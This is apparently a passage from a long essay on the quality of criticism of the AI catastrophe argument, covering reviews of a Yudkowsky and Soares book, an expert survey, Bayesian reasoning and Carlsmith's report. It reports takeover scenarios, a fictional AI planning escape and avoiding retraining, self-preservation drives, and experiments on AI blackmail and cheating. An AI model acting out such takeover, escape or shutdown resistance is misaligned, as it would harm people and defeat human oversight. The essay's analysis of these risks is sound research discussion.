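Reason objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into the meaning of "intelligence". If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including winning fights with them, it will certainly win. But the definition is no evidence about whether the machines companies build will be like that.

Collier made a more detailed version of this objection after Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered her review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms had written that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier pointed out that such a system could obviously take over the world, but that an AI could be cleverer than any human expert and still be unable to do so. The scenarios in the book and in MIRI's earlier writing rely heavily on engineered biology,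 and the biologists she had asked were all extremely sceptical that an AI could engineer biology this way without many slow rounds of laboratory experiments. She expects a wide range of abilities at which AI surpasses experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks what happens in that range would depend on how people respond.

The main reply is that AI won't stay in that range. One reader drew a comparison to chess, where teams of people and computers once did well but a person now only adds mistakes. People supervising ever more capable AI may likewise eventually contribute nothing. This is a good reason to expect human control to weaken, but it doesn't show how long that will take or what people could do in the meantime. Reason and Collier therefore identified a weakness in the case for premise 5, and Collier's version is better because she says which abilities a machine might lack.

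Shlegeris thinks an AI only just able to take over might kill more people than a vastly superior one, because it might have to kill them to win. The superior AI could take what it wanted and leave them alive. If he is right, whether an AI could take over and how likely it is to kill everyone are separate questions, which the book's title combines.

### Whether the book needs a sudden jump

Collier mainly objects that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability without defending that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real test. She argues that this follows only if earlier systems are too different from the superintelligence for people to learn much from them. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she thinks people will have practised on those earlier systems. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her he didn't think his arguments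 depended on a fast take-off.

Harms says the same and points to the book itself. Sable can't improve itself very much until after it has won, a deliberate choice to show that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. The book also says there might be thousands of superhuman AI systems rather than one, and its online supplement calls this question "a hard call". Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers can use everything they already know about spacecraft, but they have only one chance to deflect it, because a failure would kill everyone.

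Collier accepted part of this. She agreed that "intelligence explosion" was the wrong phrase, and the published review now refers to fast take-off in places where the version Harms quoted referred to an explosion. She still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier AI, because Sable becomes able to plan its escape during a single night of thinking. Another reader showed that some of her supporting details were wrong. In the story, for example, earlier models had already thought about avoiding retraining, and the engineers gave Sable its first private language to think in. Collier conceded that she should have been more specific about the language, but noted that Sable later develops new ways of thinking that its makers can't follow.

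Barnett questioned the idea of a single test. He imagined a society that gradually improves people through genetic engineering. The improved people might end up holding most of the power, but nobody would have built "the superhuman" on any particular day. He expects control to pass to AI just as gradually, with people correcting mistakes as they go. One reply was that the point of no return could come long before anyone noticed a takeover, which is close to Christiano's first scenario, in which people slowly lose control.

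Harms is right that the danger of an irreversible mistake doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, but gradual progress would make that mistake less likely. Collier's objection therefore weakens the claim that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone much more than the claim that it is dangerous. Harms agrees that the book doesn't prove certainty, and wrote that what matters is how good alignment research is when somebody builds a superintelligence, not how good it is today. Mowshowitz, one of the book's warmest reviewers, would also add the word "probably" before "dies".

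### Objections to the remedy

Outsiders and insiders sounded most alike when discussing what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do. Ball thinks threatening to bomb other countries' AI projects could start a nuclear war, and he doubts China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea. In *Book of the Day*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, McLauchlan doubts a moratorium will happen. MacAskill calls it extremely unlikely and says it might do harm, because slower competitors could catch up with the leaders during a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such doubts by saying that every government has an interest in its own people's survival, just as it has an interest in avoiding nuclear war.

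Collier said the limit on chips would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so hardly any households or small firms own that many, and that people could keep using the AI they already have. One reader estimated that more than a tenth of the value of America's 500 largest listed companies depended on AI, and expected a ban to cause a market crash and perhaps a small recession. That would be serious, but Collier's phrase suggests something worse. These objections all concern policy, and the catastrophe argument could be sound even if they are all right.

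### Misreadings and personal history

Insiders have read so much of Yudkowsky's earlier work that they sometimes review it instead of the book. Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe we can learn anything from studying current AI. Harms answered that the book is full of examples from current AI and calls researchers who study the insides of models "heroes". Collier also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't changed their conclusions since 2008, although the technology had changed. It is fair to ask why evidence about completely different machines always supports the same conclusion, but the conclusion could have been right all along. She also objected that the book's defenders were supplying better arguments than those in the book.

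MIRI's side made a worse mistake. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a long reply to MacAskill that presented him as wanting governments to do little while companies raced ahead. MacAskill answered that he expected a massive acceleration of AI research, had written about the need to slow it down, and did not object to governments monitoring computing power. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent and wants to try many partial measures at once. Bensinger later told Shlegeris that he had relied partly on an older impression of MacAskill as unworried about near-term disasters. He also thought MacAskill's review had invited the misunderstanding and had misrepresented MIRI in several places. After they cleared this up, Bensinger concluded that the two sides probably agreed on much of what MIRI cares about most.

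MacAskill also disliked the book for a reason unrelated to its premises. He once failed to persuade someone rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, because the person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they thought was stupid. Shlegeris also considered whether Yudkowsky and Soares make good public representatives for the field. Both insiders were judging the argument by its social effects, which insiders often criticise outsiders for doing.

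Reviewers in both groups discussed the authors as well as the argument. Ball mentions that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired a cryptocurrency executive and the leader of a violent cult. Transformer's *Book Review*, from a publication close to the AI risk community, opens by comparing Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy and calls the book a chore to read. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* goes furthest, arguing that the book's content is less interesting than the worldview its authors leave out. An outsider writing in Arc, by contrast, strongly disagrees with the authors' hopes of re-engineering humanity but still thinks dismissing their argument would be unwise.

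One reviewer somewhere between the two groups published evidence against his own objection. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added a recent Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would. This suggests that the models preferred to avoid punishing anyone, which supports the claim that AI can come to want things, although a preference for mercy is not the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

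### Who received an answer

In this sample, Yudkowsky or his colleagues are known to have answered three of the five insiders and none of the outsiders. The replies improved the criticism. Collier stopped using the phrase "intelligence explosion", separated the claim that AI is dangerous from the claim that it will certainly kill everyone, and asked which practical abilities a takeover would require. Most of this came only after Harms had replied and asked readers what he was missing. Ball had pointed to the same gap in premise 5, but nobody from MIRI is known to have asked him what he meant.

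## Why outside criticism is often weak

Ball noticed that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't show why safeguards must fail, but he didn't develop the point. He may not have known what insiders had written about safeguards. He may also have run out of space, or doubted that Spectator readers wanted more. Insiders often attribute weak criticism to critics' lack of knowledge. But critics may also have little to gain from careful criticism, or the catastrophe argument may be hard to pin down. The AI risk community may attract and keep people who already agree with it, and insiders may judge critics by standards that outsiders can hardly meet. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

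### What AI experts know about the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who work on AI to find out the reasons for experts' doubts. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

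Many of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little of the safety literature. For instance, 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it. In the results, that is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16 percent more knew a little, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. AI experts as a whole may know even less than the survey suggests, since people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

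Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. A more striking comparison rests on very few people. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Fewer than a quarter of respondents counted as familiar with that term, so the 15 percent is three or four people.

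The average answers also differed by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
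| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in the safety column are consistent with a group of seven people. Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey. They could account for most of the correlation. Suppose they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale. They also disagreed far more strongly that the risks are overstated, so a rough calculation gives a correlation of about −0.2 from the differences between the two groups, even if familiarity was unrelated to opinion among the other respondents.

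The answers about self-preservation fit least well with the view that critics are simply ignorant, because they suggest that people can know an idea without knowing what insiders call it. The statement about self-preservation is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Seventy percent of academics had at most heard of that term, yet on average they agreed with the idea almost as much as the safety researchers did.

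Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reading about AI risk makes people worry, because people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Field's survey included a small experiment that could help separate these two explanations. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

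The experiment is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. The reading took less than five minutes, and 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The written comments are more informative. One respondent complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. People can reasonably disagree about whether a trend will continue, and more reading might not settle it. In a longer forecasting study, sceptics who had engaged with the arguments in depth also stayed sceptical.

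Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. This is plausible for some published critics, such as Schmidt, whose question about turning the computers off shows no knowledge of the standard reply. But LeCun described the reply from instrumental convergence before rejecting it, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the treacherous turn, and Thorstad knows the literature as well as most insiders do. Knowing the literature probably makes the difference between a poor objection and a passable one, but unfamiliarity doesn't explain why so few critics who know it write a good one.

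### Little to gain from a rebuttal

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that sceptical AI researchers generally won't take the time to read everything and explain carefully why they disagree. Other doubters may worry about sounding ignorant, and they have little reason to become experts in a subject they consider unimportant. People who worry about AI catastrophe won't soon learn of their mistakes from events either, because the outcomes they care about lie far in the future.

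After Garfinkel's talk, a doctoral student in machine learning who doubted the risk asked how to help. Garfinkel recommended conversations and simple blog posts, and said the shortage of sceptical writing was partly why he had given the talk. His advice was sensible, but writing such posts won't help the student much towards a doctorate.

If low reward is the problem, experts should have more to say when someone asks them. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments about AI risk and asking for their views. Field later drew the nine survey statements from objections in 42 of the transcripts. Many of the researchers had presumably never published their objections, but the common ones were familiar, such as that AGI is too far away or that people can turn AI off. The interviews support the idea that experts' doubts go unwritten, but they don't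 show that the unwritten doubts include excellent objections.

Outside critics are also limited by the space they usually get. A newspaper opinion piece is often about 800 words long, so a writer who covered all 16 gaps that Grace found in the argument would have 50 words for each, including any explanation of the argument itself. Most would sensibly choose one gap and make it vivid. The result may be good journalism but look to insiders like a failure to engage.

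Philosophers can advance their careers by publishing papers about whether a rational agent would seek power, and several of the most careful critiques come from philosophers such as Thorstad, Gallow, and Müller and Cannon. Machine learning researchers usually advance by building something that works. This could explain why LeCun and Ng, who know far more about the technology than most people, made their objections in posts, letters and interviews.

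In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) was surprised to find no sceptical work as deep as the best writing that argues for the risk. He wanted a full argument that superintelligence would bring only the ordinary kinds of danger that people know how to handle. He suggested that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a serious book. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has since partly filled the gap.

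Some critics have a lot to gain from a rebuttal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by noting that critics accuse their company of doing work that will destroy the world. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it also gave them a reason to write a long and specific critique, with arguments that a critic with nothing at stake might not have bothered to work out. For example, they deny that there is a sharp line between AI that people can correct and AI that can defeat them. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off like a tool but which can't take over the world either.

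Money could also discourage criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses a special issue of a journal whose contributors include Gebru's co-author Torres, and quotes a complaint that mainstream computer science publications are limited by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". This pressure may limit research that embarrasses AI companies, but it explains weak replies to the catastrophe argument less convincingly, since it should also discourage warnings that the companies' products could kill everyone.

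### No agreed text to answer

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", and no single text that unites the AI safety community. Garfinkel had a similar problem in 2018. When he asked people why they worried about AI, their answers varied. Many people had in mind blog posts they had never written, and he couldn't judge the strength of arguments that existed only in their heads.

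A sceptic planning a full critique asked an effective altruism forum for the best single article arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10 percent. The sceptic had considered Carlsmith's report but feared it didn't represent people who were seriously worried, because Carlsmith had originally put the risk at only 5 percent. The question received 12 answers. Readers suggested Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, a survey of AI risks by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and several other texts. One safety researcher answered that no single article was both comprehensive and up to date. Afterwards the sceptic was unsure whether to write the critique at all.

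*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists each argument separately, with objections. One is the "second species" argument, that people dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a more able species would dominate people. Such a list helps critics find the version they want to answer, but it also shows how much work a complete reply would take. Some critics refuse to attempt one. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* dismisses long lists of arguments on the grounds that a single argument is easier to examine. That saves time, but a list's length has no bearing on whether any argument on it is right. A better shortcut is to attack a premise that several of the arguments share.

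One reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that scholars routinely work through several texts to find the best version of a view. That is true, and a critic can always choose and name one version, but believers can then answer that the real argument is somewhere else. Collier complained of something similar when defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book supplied better arguments than the ones in it.

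The reviews of that book are a rough test of how much it matters that the arguments are scattered. All the reviewers had the same text, yet most of the outsiders still missed its premises. The sample is small, but it suggests that scattered arguments aren't the whole explanation.

The best sceptical writing is scattered too. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges recommends the work of Beren Millidge, who thinks it is fairly straightforward to align AI agents built from today's language models. Segyges had read about half of Millidge's blog posts, but realised only while collecting links that Millidge had "essentially written a major work on AI alignment" in separate posts over several years. A newspaper columnist with a week to prepare would have little chance of finding these arguments, let alone improving on them.

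### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose 100 capable people each spend a week on the catastrophe argument. Twenty find it convincing and work on it for the next ten years, while the other 80 go back to what they were doing. The believers will have spent about 10,400 weeks on the question, compared with 80 for the doubters. The believers will have ready answers to every common objection, whether or not the argument is sound.

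In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) cites this kind of selection as one of his main reasons to distrust very high estimates of the risk. He is a forecaster who puts the risk by 2070 at about 10 percent. He thinks selection affects which arguments people find and pass on, because a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger and no community has worked as hard on arguments against it.

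One of his fellow forecasters compared people who argue that AI could cause catastrophe to Christian apologists. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so an impartial reader may find that the defenders have the better replies. Defenders of evolution had a similar advantage over creationists, and they were right, so having the better replies is weak evidence by itself of whether a side is right or wrong. The forecaster suspected that doubters of AI catastrophe would argue their case much better if they spent years on it.

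Sempere also reports that, according to believers, each newcomer rejects the argument for a different reason and usually changes their mind once that reason is discussed. In these conversations, one person is arguing against answers that a whole community has prepared. Nobody collects all the newcomers' objections and weighs them together against the whole argument.

A commenter who thought the danger very great gave three replies. First, people outside the community have put plenty of effort into finding objections, though mostly shallow ones that might win a casual conversation. Second, the field is old enough that a difference in effort matters less than it once did. If one side works ten times as hard, that strongly affects who finds the first ten arguments, but has much less effect by the thousandth. Third, the wider culture pushes people to dismiss the idea because it sounds like science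 fiction. The second reply is the best, though it applies mainly to abstract arguments. New models and experiments keep producing evidence, and someone has to look for the sceptical interpretation of each new result as well as the alarming one.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the AI safety community recruits people and spreads its ideas. It focuses on online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues ask readers to imagine a computer science student who wants to use AI ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. By then, one community has shaped the student's friendships, career and idea of what counts as good evidence.

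Most academic fields also have their own societies, advisers and journals. Ahmed and colleagues don't show that any premise of the catastrophe argument is false, but their account explains why agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it looks. Many insiders learned the argument in the same places and from the same people. One whose estimate was about 5 percent said it came partly from deferring, though not fully, to more worried experts. Counting that estimate as independent support would count the experts' opinion twice.

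AI safety's separation from universities may add to the problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Journal editors, for example, can send a paper to reviewers who don't share its assumptions, while a forum post usually reaches people who chose to read the forum. AI safety is also divided from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in each field have ties mainly to others in that field, and that the links between the two fields are few and fragile. Many of the critics who object to the attention catastrophe receives are on the ethics side, so safety researchers may seldom meet them as colleagues.

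Funding has also been concentrated. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset covering two decades, records about $764 million in itemised grants. For years most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, whose annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. Recruitment, training and other field-building received the largest share, about $326 million, although that figure includes some large government programmes. A critic who wanted funding to spend two years arguing that the field rested on a mistake had few places to apply, and the most obvious was the field's main donor.

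That donor did tolerate disagreement about the size of the danger, and it employed Carlsmith despite his low original estimate. The field also depends less on a single donor now, because government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million from Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) alone. But a government institute set up to test dangerous models has no particular reason to pay for a critique of the idea that they are dangerous, so public money hasn't necessarily created jobs for the field's critics.

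### Critics who become insiders

In 2019, when insiders were discussing their lack of good critics online, a sceptical machine learning engineer with a doctorate in semiconductors offered to help. Someone replied, without turning the offer down, that they wanted a critic who would commit for the long term, ideally with something still at stake two years later. Objections do improve when critics have to defend them, but a critic who spends two years answering insiders on their own forum has become an insider.

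Insiders can therefore lose a good outside critic without anyone changing their mind about AI. Some critics do come to agree that the danger is serious, as Holden Karnofsky did before he helped to lead Open Philanthropy. Others, like Garfinkel, still doubt much of the argument but work alongside believers. One of Sempere's colleagues pointed out that insiders treat Garfinkel and Shah as sceptics, though both still think AI is very important. Someone much more doubtful than either would have little reason to stay.

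The comparison between insiders and outsiders depends heavily on how one classifies a few people near the boundary. Hanson has made a detailed case against a sudden leap, Thorstad has written the most careful philosophical critique of runaway growth, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is one of the longest replies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The outsiders' record looks much worse if all three works count as insider criticism than if they count as outsider criticism.

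Insiders' standards also exclude some critics. One participant in the 2019 discussion noted that some rely on common-sense ethics instead of adding up consequences, and that others won't put probabilities on future events. An insider may take such a refusal as a sign that the critic hasn't thought hard enough. Yet Nielsen, who takes the danger very seriously, also rejects the idea of a "probability of doom", because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. He thinks the phrase is useful mainly for marketing.

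Machine learning researchers and philosophers can honestly find each other's best arguments weak because they judge them by different standards. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety with a philosophical one. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which are likely to get worse, while philosophers consider the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current machine could carry out. An engineer may therefore see the sand counter in Bostrom's thought experiment as a story with no evidence behind it, and a philosopher may think the engineer's demand for evidence overlooks the fact that the dangerous system doesn't exist yet.

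Nielsen thinks the arguments on both sides are poor because the question is extraordinarily hard. Physicists once found it absurd that a moving clock runs slow, but experiments soon forced them to accept it. No comparable evidence has forced people to agree about superintelligence, so he thinks many choose their position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He wrote this in 2023, before most of the experiments on blackmail and cheating by AI models, and believers and critics still disagree about what those results mean. The difficulty of the question explains why nobody has produced a decisive refutation, but not why Grace could find so many gaps in the argument while many outside critics repeated the same two or three.

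### Whether a lack of good critics supports the argument

Believers are justified in treating their critics' weakness as evidence that they are right only if weak criticism is more likely when the argument is sound than when it is unsound. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, which multiplies the original odds that the argument is sound by the ratio of those two probabilities.

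Suppose that many qualified people have looked for a strong objection to the argument and nobody has published one. If the argument is sound, the chance of this might be 0.9. If it is unsound, the chance might be only 0.1, because somebody would probably have found the flaw. The lack of a published objection is then nine times as likely if the argument is sound. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the argument was sound, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to even odds, or 50 percent.

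Now suppose that few qualified people have tried to refute the argument. The chance that no strong objection has appeared is then perhaps 0.8 if the argument is sound and 0.6 if it is flawed. The 0.8 is lower than the earlier 0.9 because a bad objection can more easily pass for a strong one when few people check it. The ratio is only 1.33, so a 10 percent belief in the argument rises to about 13 percent.

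The number of people who examine an argument matters because each one is another chance to find a flaw. Suppose the argument is unsound and each qualified person who examines it has a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw and publishing it. The chance that nobody publishes it is about 60 percent with ten people (0.95^10) and about 10 percent with 45 (0.95^45). This assumes that they work independently. Forty-five people who learned the argument on the same forum might be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

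Believers may also have less evidence than they think, because they know only that insiders report no good critics, and insiders may have missed some. Suppose many qualified people have looked for strong objections, and the chance that one exists is 0.1 if the argument is sound and 0.9 if it is unsound. Suppose also that insiders overlook a strong objection, or credit it to one of their own, half the time. The chance that insiders report no good critics is then 0.95 if the argument is sound (0.9 plus half of 0.1) and 0.55 if it is unsound (0.1 plus half of 0.9). The ratio of these chances is about 1.7, down from 9 if insiders recognized every good critic.

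| Situation | Chance of the evidence if the argument is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Ratio | A 10 percent belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many qualified people try | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50 percent |
| Few try | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13 percent |
| Many try, but insiders miss half of the strong objections | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 16 percent |

These numbers are all invented, but we can say roughly which case fits. In 2018 Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. Doubters had even less reason to study the argument closely, so the lack of good critics then was about as informative as in the second row. Far more people have examined the argument since, so a lack of good critics would be more informative now. But philosophers, economists and computer scientists have published serious objections to the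 intelligence explosion, to power-seeking and to the idea that people can't keep control.

The rule also applies regardless of who raised an objection. A flaw is just as damaging to the argument when an insider finds it, so a believer who becomes more confident because Pinker's objections are weak should become less confident because Grace's are strong.

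## Prizes, commissioned reviews and long written exchanges

Careful criticism can take weeks, and most people who could write it are busy with other work. Insiders have tried to get more of it by debating critics at length, commissioning reviews, offering prizes and paying people who find mistakes. Some of these efforts changed someone's publicly stated views, but the most expensive were not the most successful.

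### Two early exchanges

The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky was unpaid and had no moderator or vote. For several weeks they posted on the same blog and answered each other at whatever length they liked, while readers commented. Neither gave up his position on whether AI would advance in a sudden leap, but they wrote down enough specific expectations for readers to check more than a decade later.

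Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had clearer effects. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give, so the institute had a practical reason to answer him. He had already been asking questions for a year. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI. Tallinn admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

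Before publishing *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky showed a draft to the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writings. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser put Karnofsky's best-known objection in the second group. Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post created for separate discussion of this point, repeats his example of Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays them, and the driver decides where to go. If advanced AI worked the same way, it would have no reason to seek power, and premise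 4 of the classic argument would fail.

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, and wrote a long reply solely to his objection that AI could be built as a tool, like a route planner, rather than as an agent. People can easily say what makes a route good and see whether a route makes sense. But a superintelligent planner might produce plans too complicated for anyone to check, so its users would still depend on its having the right criteria. The objection has also weakened now that companies sell agents as well as tools.

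Karnofsky changed his mind slowly. In October 2013 he was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who at the institute was doing what, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013). In 2016 he wrote that his views had changed and that he now considered AI risk a major priority. Open Philanthropy announced in a 2023 newsletter that he was taking three months' leave to work on AI safety full time. How much the institute's replies influenced him is unclear, since he had also spent those years talking to many other people about AI.

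### Twelve reviews of one report

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked a range of people to review his report on power-seeking AI. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to 12 of the reviews, two of them added later, and to some of his replies. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in that form.

The questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers to summarise the argument in their own words, say what they found unconvincing and give rough probabilities. The summary let Carlsmith see whether a reviewer had understood him before he answered the objections.

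The table lists each reviewer's probability for Carlsmith's whole argument and for its third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

| Reviewer | Third premise | Whole argument | A main disagreement with Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 95% | Over 77% | People would respond badly even to clear early warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% | Powerful AI will come sooner, perhaps without useful warnings |
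| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% | The report should ask what success requires, not only how to avoid disaster |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% | Safe AI systems may counterbalance dangerous ones |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% | Biases, not only costs and benefits, will affect what companies deploy |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% | |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | People are more likely to prevent serious failures |
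| David Wallace | 30% | 2% | Learning to build such systems may involve learning to understand their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% | Early failures will lead people to correct the problem |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% | Competition and other AI will make correction fairly easy |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% | It may be easy in practice to select against power-seeking |
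| Anonymous computer scientist | None given | Below 0.001% | Misuse by people and misaligned AI are hard to separate |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% | The report lacks a positive argument for instrumental convergence |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost four million, but the median is about 3 percent, close to Carlsmith's figure. Asking about each premise also showed where people disagreed. Thorstad gave a 75 percent chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, which is higher than Carlsmith's 65 percent, so his doubts don't come from thinking AI is far off. Wallace gave that premise only 10 percent, but gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to serious damage if the earlier premises held.

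Several reviews contain strong objections. Garfinkel pointed out that thousands of people with different skills built the International Space Station. If AI systems divide work in a similar way, comparing them to institutions may be more useful than comparing them to a human mind. Carlsmith called one of Garfinkel's points about this important and useful. He noted that Google is in some sense an agent, but that anyone who treated it as a very large person would often predict its behaviour wrongly. Aschenbrenner argued that China is already a powerful agent with goals many people dislike, and that competition generally keeps such agents in check.

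Soares objected to the report's structure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that figure was much too low. Multiplying six probabilities tends to give a small number, especially if people hesitate to put any of them near 100 percent. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If it requires six things, and each has an 80 percent chance of going right given that the earlier ones did, humanity has only a 26 percent chance of surviving. Both calculations are valid, and a careful forecaster should get the same answer either way, but people who choose their numbers by feel often won't.

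Garfinkel wrote that the section on why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other section. Carlsmith later acknowledged that his discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts, and noted that several reviews, including Garfinkel's, had criticised it. Thorstad developed his own objection into the 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's overall estimate nevertheless rose to more than 10 percent in May 2022, though there is no evidence that the reviews caused this.

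The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and safety researchers, but one reader was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy later paid for a review by people further from the community, recommending a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project before FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters made individual forecasts and then challenged one another's views. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their final medians with Carlsmith's original estimates.

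| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| The whole argument | 5% | 1% |

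The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith of the first three premises, including the one about technical difficulty, but they doubted that the failures would do so much damage or that people would be unable to stop them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how society would respond, which many published critiques hardly discuss.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters' estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he didn't know how far to trust forecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that he had to move a little, because he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers.

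### Prizes

The effective altruism movement held a contest for criticism of itself in 2022. Organisers from within the movement received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Before the judging, Mowshowitz complained that the rules favoured critics who accepted the movement's basic framework, and Alexander complained that movements enjoy hearing they have deep, general faults because nobody in particular has to fix them. Alexander thought specific criticism was rarer and more useful.

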